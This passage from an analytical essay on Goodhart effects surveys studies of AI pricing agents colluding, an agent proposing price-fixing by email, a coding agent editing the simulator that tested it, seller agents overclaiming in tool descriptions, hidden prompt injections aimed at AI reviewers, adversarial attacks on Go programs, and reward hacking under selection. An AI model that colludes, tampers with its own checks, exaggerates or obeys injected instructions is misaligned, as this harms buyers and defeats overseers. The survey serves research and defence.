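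The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulations from there. The agent then charged more. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices.

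Garra repeated the prompt comparison on DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second, they ended above the competitive level in 29% of runs.

The way a seller uses the model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high against a copy of themselves. Agents that periodically received a summary of their own profits and replied with a set of probabilities for different prices moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss an important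 cause of high prices.

### Markets with several different models

Real competitors may well buy their pricing software from different suppliers. Lee tested this case with small, cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to minimum reasoning. Each market had four firms and ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated each combination of models 20 times. The profit index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. The buyers' index is 0 if buyers do as badly as under a monopoly and 1 if they do as well as under competition.

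| Models in the market | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The GPT market shows how profit can fail as a measure of collusion. In most runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. The firms earned less than they would have under competition, so an authority that looked for unusually high profits would find nothing wrong.

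High prices in Lee's markets persisted largely because of inertia, not the fear of retaliation assumed in the usual theory of collusion. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, then both models almost stopped adjusting them. When a rival newly undercut them later in the run, Gemini lowered its price in the next round 22% of the time and Claude 18%. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the firms stayed at 3.00 throughout the final rounds, far above the most profitable price.

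Any seller that keeps adjusting its price can exploit such a market. When Gemini and DeepSeek firms shared a market, the Gemini firms charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. The Gemini firms' high opening price had helped both groups, but the DeepSeek firms' slightly lower average price gave them a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini firms.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The market with all four models was close to competitive, but Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profits than either did alone. These differences are uncertain because each market was run 20 times, and none of the effects of mixing remained significant in Lee's main statistical test after correction for multiple comparisons.

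In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers' aims and information instead of their suppliers. They ran their agents on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and told each one in the prompt how far ahead to plan.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
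| One language model, one trial-and-error learner | 2 to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The repeated-pricing formula predicts the effect of patience. A seller that puts little value on future profits gains by cutting its price, and a patient rival that expects this has less reason to keep its own price high. Information matters because a seller can't respond to a price cut it doesn't see. A difference in model size doesn't change the incentives in this way, and in these experiments the larger model tended to set a high price that the smaller one followed. Together with Lee's results, this suggests that differences in sellers' goals and information weaken collusion more dependably than differences in which model they use.

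### When sellers can write to each other

In all these experiments, sellers could signal to one another only through their prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on running businesses, removed that restriction in Vending-Bench Arena. Several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another, but each is scored on its own final bank balance. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals and that they had accepted. This is ordinary price-fixing, and an investigator could find the written agreement.

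Andon Labs also runs a single-agent version of the test, with no rival machines run by other models. Press reports have sometimes confused the two versions. A high balance in the single-agent version cannot be evidence that price-fixing is profitable, because the agent has no competitor to fix prices with.

### Remedies for algorithmic collusion

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in markets where two firms choose how much of several goods to produce. The firms can collude by dividing the goods between them, so that each becomes the main supplier of some. Without any intervention, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. When the researchers added an outside program that looked for signs of collusion in the public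 market results and imposed penalties under published rules, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

Garra compared three remedies in the pricing market with two DeepSeek sellers. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced the profits that agents saw by an expected fine, which grew with how far and how long a seller had priced above the competitive level. The third added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The first two columns of figures are for the prompt that had led to higher prices.

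| Remedy | Price index | Runs above the competitive price | Price index, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Expected fines | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Additional seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The ranking is only rough because each condition had just seven runs, all with the same model. As in the production experiment, changing the sellers' payoffs worked better than changing their instructions. The fines worked even though the agents never learned the rule behind them and their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed it.

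The additional seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, so part of the effect is ordinary competition. It pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for the new market, which could drive firms out of a real market. It is hard to use as a routine remedy because someone would have to run the additional business.

Garra's fines depend on knowing the competitive price. This is easy in a simulation, where the researcher chooses the costs and demand, but a real authority would have to estimate the price, probably from the sellers' own data. If the estimate relied on reported costs, sellers would gain by overstating them, and the authority would be using a proxy that the sellers can influence.

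Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could instead limit the data that pricing programs share and encourage sellers to use different programs. Their results support limits on data more clearly than a simple rule about suppliers, since an authority that counted suppliers would rate Lee's market with Gemini and Claude as safer than one with DeepSeek alone, even though prices were much higher with Gemini and Claude.

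Deciding whom to punish is also difficult. If an authority fined the firm whose program raised prices, it would often fine the one that gained least, like the Gemini sellers that shared a market with DeepSeek. Fining the firm with the largest gain could punish a seller that had only undercut the others.

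## Deliberate exploitation of another system's metric

A seller can undercut its rivals without knowing how their pricing programs work. But an opponent that knows how a system makes its choices can do more damage, because it can create conditions in which the system harms itself by optimizing its metric.

Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which applicants will repay a loan. One applicant exploits the metric by sending only true information but arranging their finances to fit a pattern that the program overrates. Another corrupts the evidence by sending forged payslips. A third takes over the scoring system by breaking into the bank's computers and changing the scores. Manheim calls these adversarial optimization, input spoofing and goal co-option, respectively. The bank makes a bad loan each time, but a better formula would have prevented only the first.

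### Options chosen for their errors

In Manheim's model of goal poisoning, a victim wants options with a high true worth, x, and an opponent wants it to end up with a low one. The victim can't observe x and relies on a score:

X = x + error

The errors in the victim's scores are typically larger for some options than for others. The opponent knows which options have large errors, while the victim treats all scores alike. The opponent therefore offers poor options that are hard to measure, and the victim picks the one with the highest score.

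Suppose the victim has ten honest options and the opponent plants ten more.

| Options | True worth of each | Standard deviation of the error | Best score among the ten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Planted | −1 | 5 | 6.7 |

The victim picks a planted option about 93% of the time, so its choice is worth −0.86 on average. Picking at random from all twenty would give an average of 0. Even a single planted option would win about 24% of the time. (Manheim writes that the opponent looks for options with a low score X, not a low worth x. That works only if the victim scores them again, since an option that kept its low score would never win.)

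Selection still helped when luck affected the job interviews. Here, selection does harm because the opponent has made the large errors fall on the bad options, as with the grading bug that affected only broken programs.

The attack also depends on the victim lacking information about how reliable each score is. If the victim had the typical size of each score's error, and assumed that worth has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across options, it would divide the honest scores by 2 and the planted ones by 26 to estimate their worth. The best honest option would have an estimated worth of about 1.3 and the best planted one about 0.26, so the victim would almost always choose an honest option.

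### Enron and the congestion model

Manheim's real-world example of an attack on a known optimizer comes from the energy company Enron. After California restructured its electricity market in 1996, a new grid operator, CAISO, scheduled the flow of power and paid traders whose schedules relieved congested lines. According to CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002), its software used a simplified model in which power followed the route named in the contract, although real power often flowed differently.

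Enron's "Death Star" strategy exploited the difference between scheduled power flow, which the grid operator used as a proxy, and actual congestion relief, which was the goal. Enron scheduled power through California against the direction of the congestion, then back to the starting point over lines outside the operator's network. These schedules relieved congestion in the operator's model, so the operator paid Enron. CorpWatch's *Internal Memos Connect Enron to California Energy Crisis* quotes an Enron memo saying that the company got paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion".

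CAISO identified about $2.8 million that Enron earned between 1998 and 2001 from schedules that may have been circular, including $484,000 from Death Star routes. Other companies earned about $11.7 million from similar schedules. CAISO often could not tell which schedules represented real deliveries. California's annual power costs rose from $7 billion in 1999 to $26.7 billion in 2001, so exploiting the congestion model can explain very little of the crisis. *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a staff report from the federal energy regulator FERC, concluded that manipulation succeeded only because supply was short and the market was badly designed.

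Much of what Enron did in California was illegal, although Manheim says it acted legally in strategically timing maintenance on plants and power lines. Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's western power trading, pleaded guilty in October 2002 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The charge included submitting false schedules that made lines appear congested and then taking payment for relieving the congestion, according to the Department of Justice's *Transcript of Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson News Conference* (2002). CBS News' *Enron 'Mastermind' Pleads Guilty* quotes Belden telling the judge, "I did it because I was trying to maximize profit for Enron." FERC's staff also found that many of the strategies broke anti-gaming rules.

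Enron exploited the metric and also falsified the information it relied on. In the summer of 2000, it scheduled power exports, collected $54,000 for the congestion they were supposed to relieve, and cancelled them after the market had closed. The grid operator banned the practice the day after the last case. A better model of power flows would not have prevented this, because the exports never took place.

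In 2000 Enron also routinely overstated its customers' demand by 500 to 1,000 megawatts so that it could deliver extra power and receive the last-minute price. But the state's large utilities were understating their own demand at the time, and the extra power was real. CAISO found that the false figures reduced the gap it had to fill at the last minute.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost

In the board game Go, both players see the whole board and may make only legal moves. Neither can submit a false schedule, so any deliberate exploitation has to target the opponent's metric.

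KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network estimates each side's chance of winning, and the program searches for moves that lead to positions with a high estimate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

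The attacker was a bad Go player and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances, though a good proxy in ordinary games, was badly wrong in these positions, so this was an extremal failure that an opponent caused on purpose. Searching further ahead helped only partly, as the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

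KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. The retrained KataGo of December 2023 handled the original attack well, but a new attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, beat it in 91% of games using an unrelated trick. The researchers also put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat the earlier attackers, but a new one trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program won 81% of games. In both tests the defending program examined 512 positions per move.

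The last defence used a different type of neural network, but the ring attack still worked. This leaves KataGo's training on games against itself as a likely cause. Those games are unlikely to expose its blind spots, because its opponent shares them.

More search weakened some of these attacks, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Stronger networks have appeared since, including two that KataGo's project site added in March and April 2026. KataGo's *Extra Networks* reports that training on known blind spots continued through 2025. Higher ratings alone are weak evidence that the problem is gone, because they come from games between KataGo networks, not against attackers trained to beat them.

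Agents that are similarly strong in ordinary play can differ widely in how well they resist attack. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers trained only one such opponent for each defence, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### False evidence and missing evidence

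Input spoofing can occur in financial markets. Suppose a trading program estimates demand from the percentage of orders that are buy orders. With 500 genuine buy orders and 500 genuine sell orders, the figure is 50%. If someone posts another 1,000 buy orders that they intend to cancel, it rises to 75%. The program may then buy, raising the price at which the spoofer can sell.

Posting orders that a trader always meant to cancel is illegal and creates false evidence. Manheim distinguishes this from making real trades to start a price movement that others will follow. He classes such trades as adversarial optimization because they change the market and the victim misinterprets the change.

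An opponent can also hide part of the evidence. Suppose 100 people buy a product, and 60 would give it five stars while 40 would give it one. The seller can raise the average rating by adding fake reviews or by persuading unhappy customers not to post.

| What the seller does | Reviews | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 3.4 |
| Adds 100 fake five-star reviews | 200 | 4.2 |
| Persuades 30 unhappy customers to stay silent | 70 | 4.4 |

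The filtered rating is the highest of the three even though every review is genuine. A website that verified each reviewer's purchase would catch the fake reviews but not the filtering. As Manheim points out, filtering can work even in systems where nobody can insert false data.

### Text written for AI reviewers

When scientists use language models to review papers, authors can try to influence the reviews by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 preprints with such instructions, such as a demand for only positive comments. The true number of manuscripts with hidden instructions is probably higher, because authors could include an instruction during review and remove it before making the paper public.

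An instruction included in a paper may not work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a language model with wording found in real papers. The model mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to, and its review was positive with or without the instruction. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) nevertheless found a high risk of manipulation in broader tests. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which surveys this research, reports that some models remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant.

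These instructions don't fit neatly into Manheim's categories. A hidden instruction reaches the reviewer as part of the paper, as false evidence would, but it contains no claim about the research. If it works, it changes the model's goal, which is closer to goal co-option. But Manheim defines co-option as control over a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and the paper's author has no such control. A language model receives both instructions and evidence as text, so an author who supplies the evidence can sometimes also supply instructions.

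Authors can also raise their scores without hiding anything. The survey cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that AI reviewers were swayed by how confidently a paper stated its claims, and warns that they give too much weight to the paper's conclusions. Rewriting a paper to exploit these tendencies is an attack on the metric. Confident writing may have been a fair sign of good work when authors wrote for human readers, but anyone can now use a language model to add it.

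Conferences treat hidden instructions very differently from stylistic polishing. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, now classes hidden instructions as research misconduct. ICML, another such conference, took the same view in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models for their reviews. ICML compared hiding instructions to offering a bribe to someone who isn't supposed to accept it. Polishing a paper's style is ordinary good practice, so banning it would be hard to justify and harder to enforce.

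The ICML statement did allow hidden text that detects AI use, and in 2026 the organizers put it in every submission (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*). They caught reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and then used it. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers. This is technically the same attack on the reviewer's language model, but it gave the organizers better evidence of who had done the reviewing.

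### Tool descriptions that stopped telling tools apart

AI agents increasingly choose products and services by reading descriptions that other agents may have written. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents have systematic preferences that sellers can exploit. It also tested a seller's agent that rewrote a product description without inventing features. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied what sellers do when nobody forbids false claims.

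One experiment used ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Each site had its own set of 360 questions, such as what a product's bestseller rank was, and every tool was run in advance to see which questions it could answer. The best Amazon tool answered 92% and four answered none. An agent acting for a buyer then saw one question and the descriptions of the ten tools for that site, and picked a tool.

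Each tool also had a seller agent, whose only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. It saw a real sample of the tool's output, every current description and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool, but not the questions. The sellers could rewrite their descriptions over 19 rounds. Tang and colleagues ran the experiment with five seller models and two buyer agents, built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

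| | Vendors' original descriptions | Four of the seller models | Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed fields per description, Amazon | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Overclaimed fields per description, Instagram | 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Questions answered, Amazon | 87 to 89% | at least 80% | 29 to 31% |
| Questions answered, Instagram | 74 to 80% | 75 to 93% | 40% |

A field is overclaimed if the description promises that kind of information, such as a price or rating, but the tool returns it for fewer than half of the products or accounts. About half of what a Gemini seller's description claimed was missing from the sample that seller had seen. These sellers also copied one another until most descriptions sounded alike. The buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61 to 79% of the questions. Because the order was random, they did little better on Amazon than the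 28% expected by chance.

Descriptions help buyers choose between tools only if better tools have better descriptions, and by the end nearly all the descriptions promised everything. One database of sellers' contact details answered no questions, but buyers chose it in rounds when it claimed to collect product data. The health ministry had the same problem when both hospital departments reported 100%.

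With the other four models, false claims also increased, yet buyers answered more questions at the end than at the start in 11 of 16 markets. The new descriptions listed more of what the tools could actually do, which helped buyers choose between the capable ones. A measure can therefore become more useful even when it contains more falsehoods. However, the most capable tool's share of the choices fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and website.

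Instructions made a large difference to how much the Gemini sellers exaggerated. In shorter runs on Amazon, adding a one-sentence instruction to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild, while telling them that their revenue depended entirely on selection made it worse. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers, the exaggeration stayed mild in both cases.

### Goodhart effect or plain insecurity?

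In goal co-option, the opponent directly changes the victim's reward, labels or outputs, so it does not need to fool the victim. Manheim notes that breaking into an insecure system may take much less effort than fooling it. An intruder who only watches can also learn how the victim makes decisions and use this for the other kinds of attack.

Much of this exploitation is ordinary computer crime. Suppose a medical program recommends the right drug and an intruder changes the name before the doctor sees it. This is not a Goodhart effect, because the program's metric still matches its goal and led to the right choice. An outsider who rewrites the reward does break the link between metric and goal, but directly rather than through optimization. The break-in would work equally well on a system that hardly optimized at all, although a strong optimizer would do more damage with the new reward.

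Tampering with a metric is a Goodhart effect when the system being judged does it to score well. The coding agent edited the electricity company's simulator because passing the simulator's tests was part of its objective, and the edits made the test results a less reliable measure of whether the grid was safe. This was also a security failure, since the company had given the agent access to the test that judged it.

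Spoofing is harder to classify under Goodhart's law because it can defeat a system whose objective is exactly right. A buyer's agent whose only objective is to get its question answered may still choose a useless tool after reading a false description. If we said that every agent acts on an estimate of its goal and that this estimate is a proxy, then every successful lie would be an example of Goodhart's law, and the term would explain very little.

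The statistical definition gives a more useful boundary, because it counts spoofing as a Goodhart effect only when people falsify evidence because someone acts on it, and do so often enough to weaken a relation that used to hold. One forged invoice may lose a company money, but invoices in general remain good evidence of real debts. If forgers send half of all invoices because the company pays them automatically, an invoice is only weak evidence of a debt. The tool descriptions meet this standard, and so would fake reviews on a large scale. The same events are also examples of Campbell's first law, since the use of an indicator led people to corrupt it.

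### Does the victim have to be simpler?

Manheim suggests that "simple agents will be manipulated by agents with more accurate opponent models". The part about accurate models has some experimental support. Wang and colleagues built an attacker that tricked KataGo into ending games too early. Against a version of KataGo that examined eight positions per move, the attacker won 15% of games when it predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone and 88% when it simulated KataGo's whole search.

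The evidence suggests that sophisticated systems can be exploited too. KataGo is far better at Go than the programs that beat it, which had learned little about the game beyond how to exploit one opponent. Manheim's paper partly supports the idea that victims are simple, but he later writes that many of his failure modes are worse for more sophisticated agents.

An opponent also doesn't always need the accurate understanding of its victim that Manheim describes. The sellers in the tool market didn't know what buyers were asking, but they could see which descriptions had won in the previous round. Copying those descriptions was enough to mislead buyers built on two very capable models.

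In the Go experiments, it mattered more which side had adapted last. The attackers trained against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. In the nine-round contest, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had already trained against and then lost to the next one. Even a sophisticated AI system is in the same position if it is deployed with fixed parameters and opponents can keep testing it.

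## Whether these failures can be prevented

Nine rounds of attack and defence did not protect a Go program from the next attacker. Manheim argues that multi-agent failures are unavoidable wherever complex agents interact without coordinating. Every model is a simplification of the system it describes, so a controller that relies on one can control the system only imperfectly. Optimization then pushes the system away from the data used to build the model. The model also has to include the other agents, who have models of their own. He accepts that people can make such failures rarer, but calls it "unquestionable that they will continue to occur".

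### How simple a controller can be

A model's omissions matter only if they would change the decision. Manheim argues that models must simplify, pointing out that the possible games of Go far outnumber the atoms in the universe. But a game that large can still have a simple perfect strategy. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 1,000, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The game can unfold in roughly 10²⁶⁴ ways, but the second player can always win by taking three stones after one, two after two and one after three, so that each pair of turns removes four.

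For the claim about controllers, Manheim relies on a theorem that Conant and Ashby proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A controller, which they call a regulator, responds to events in a system, and event and response together produce an outcome. The controller is optimal if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy. They prove that in the simplest optimal controller, the response is a function of the event:

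response = h(event)

A system can keep a room at 20°C by heating in cold weather, cooling in hot weather and doing nothing in mild weather. If it sometimes heated in mild weather too, the room would usually be at 20°C but occasionally at 23°C. The temperature would vary less if the system always chose the response that leads to the more common temperature, so the mixed controller is not optimal. If two responses to mild weather led to the same temperature, using both would be needlessly complex. The simplest optimal controller therefore has one response for each event.

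Conant and Ashby's theorem requires a model to be only a function h from events to the controller's responses, and this function can be very crude. In this sense, a heater with two settings can be a model of weather with a thousand possible temperatures. The theorem implies only that a controller whose responses are not a function of events is either less than optimal or more complicated than necessary. Because the model can be so crude, the theorem does not imply that control is imperfect whenever the system is more complex than the controller's model.

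The theorem has other critics. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a controller would count as a model even if it only copied its input, and that the proof assumes the controller sees the system's state perfectly. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the theorem does not cover every good controller, despite its title. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledge that a needlessly complex controller may do just as well without being a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

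Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, for deterministic systems, with a less demanding standard of success. They count a controller as good if it can keep the system within an acceptable range indefinitely from at least one starting point, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but those beliefs may be trivial.

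Wentworth shows that an optimal controller needs a much richer model when information arrives in stages, storing it uses resources, and later information determines which of many tasks the controller faces. The controller then has to store exactly what it needs to work out how probable each state of the system is. A general-purpose AI agent comes close to meeting these conditions, since it cannot know what its users will ask for next. But this result is also about optimal control, and does not establish how much worse an agent performs if its model is slightly wrong.

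Ashby's law of requisite variety, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites alongside the theorem, gives Manheim better support. Suppose a controller faces 12 possible disturbances and has 4 responses, and each response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. Each outcome can then result from at most 4 disturbances, one per response, so the 12 disturbances must lead to at least 3 outcomes. The controller therefore cannot hold the result constant, but the outcomes might all be acceptable, such as room temperatures of 19, 20 and 21°C.

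### When leaving the data does harm

Reward models often fail on answers unlike their training data, but distance from the data does not determine the size of the error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting the highest scorer does no harm. A proxy can also fail on ordinary answers. If 5% of a model's usual answers contain a phrase that the judge greatly overrates, picking the highest-scoring of 20 answers will return one with that phrase 64% of the time.

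Wahi reports a similar failure in a working AI system that looked for defects and explained its findings. Revising the system's written instructions raised a judge model's approval rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that as selection gets stronger, true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In their abstract they call the rise and fall inevitable for best-of-n selection and similar methods, but they prove only that quality changes direction at most once. Moving away from the data is a common cause of failure, but a developer still has to find out which pattern a given proxy follows.

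### Opponents who model back

Manheim uses poker to show why other agents make control harder. Even without betting, Texas hold'em has 2.8 trillion possible deals for two players and over a thousand times as many for three. Players also have to infer one another's cards from bets that may be meant to deceive.

A player can still limit losses without predicting the opponent. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player is equally likely to have the winning or the losing hand. The player can bet another $100 or decline. If the player bets, the opponent can fold, giving up the pot, or call by matching the bet. The player always bets with the winning hand, and the table shows the player's average return for different ways of playing the losing hand.

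| Opponent | Never bluffs | Bluffs half the time | Always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | $50 | $75 | $100 |
| Always calls | $100 | $75 | $50 |

A player who bluffs at random half the time averages $75 whatever the opponent does. The other two strategies do better only if the player guesses the opponent's behaviour correctly. Every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a minimum average payoff whatever the opponent does. Manheim notes that researchers have essentially solved a version of two-player hold'em with limited betting.

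The guarantee does not cover most situations where multi-agent failures occur. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy can lose if several others change their play. When agents share interests, an equilibrium can be wasteful, as it was when two laboratories each bid 3 or 4 for telescope time. The guarantee also helps only players who can find the strategy. It applies to Go, but KataGo's play was far enough from equilibrium for a weak attacker to beat it.

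Even without a guarantee, a program can play very well. In July 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm announced that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself and did not adapt to particular opponents. The result shows that the complexity Manheim described need not prevent expert play, but it does not show that nobody could exploit Pluribus. The professionals had 10,000 hands in which to look for weaknesses, and an attacking program could practise for far longer.

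Manheim also appeals to the problem that Demski and Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent is part of the world it is trying to understand, so it cannot contain a complete model of that world, including itself. This is a good reason to expect some error in any agent's model, but we cannot infer from it how large the error will be.

### From some error to serious failure

Suppose M never differs from G by more than δ in any state that the agents can bring about. Then, however hard anyone optimizes M:

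loss from choosing the state with the highest M ≤ 2δ

If a proxy score is always within δ of the true value, the highest-scoring state is at most 2δ worse than the best one available, because at worst the chosen state is overrated by δ and the best one underrated by δ. For example, if a grader is always within 2 points of a program's true quality, the top-scoring program is at most 4 points worse than the best one submitted. An opponent who controls which programs to submit can withhold the good ones, but cannot raise this 4-point limit.

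Manheim's argument makes it likely that the error δ is greater than zero. To conclude that serious failure is inevitable, he would also need to show that the error becomes large in states that agents can reach, and that nobody will notice in time. Both happened with the two booksellers, because neither pricing rule had an upper limit. But Manheim also gives an example where people can set limits in advance. Engineers understand the physics of car collisions well enough to formally define safe behaviour for self-driving cars, even with other drivers on the road.

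A remedy can therefore reduce the error, keep agents away from states where it is large, or catch a failure early. Isolating an AI system completely would prevent multi-agent failures, but it would also prevent most useful work.

### Optimizing less

A quantilizer limits how far an agent departs from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people might take in the same job, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any harm that the proxy ignores:

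expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the base distribution / q

Suppose people doing a job cause a $1 million accident once in every 10,000 tasks, an average of $100 per task. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of their actions would cause at most $1,000 of such damage per task on average, while an agent that maximized the proxy might cause the accident every time.

The table applies this to the faulty grader, in the version where the bug struck only broken programs.

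| Fraction q | Chance of picking a program with the bug | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −3.0 |

Picking from the top 1% works best here, but a developer cannot calculate this without knowing how common the bug is. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from its top 10% at every step, a harmful sequence of three steps can become 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution.

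*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the method's advantage depends on how the proxy can be wrong. Quantilization offers the best guarantee when the true result can be much worse than its proxy score but not much better. If the true result can be better or worse without limit, only imitating people has any guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers on a car that has to climb out of a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

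More recent methods also discourage unusual outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, still choose the best of n answers but reduce the scores of untypical ones. They train a small network to predict part of the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unlike those on which the reward model is reliable:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

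They tested this on a small Llama model. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly at the best value of n and at n = 512.

| How the answer is chosen | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
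| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On school mathematics, the penalty reduced the loss caused by excessive selection from 7.7 points to 1.5. This was the only set on which Yu and colleagues trained the small network. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The penalty cannot catch a proxy's errors on typical answers, such as too high a score for the phrase that already appears in 5% of them.

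A developer can also stop optimizing earlier. Khalaf and colleagues' method finds the best stopping point, but it requires a sample of answers with both true and proxy scores. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalizes departures from a base policy and proves a lower bound on the resulting gain in true reward. Optimizing this bound prevents the agent from doing worse than the base policy. But in some cases the method cannot guarantee any improvement even though a better policy exists.

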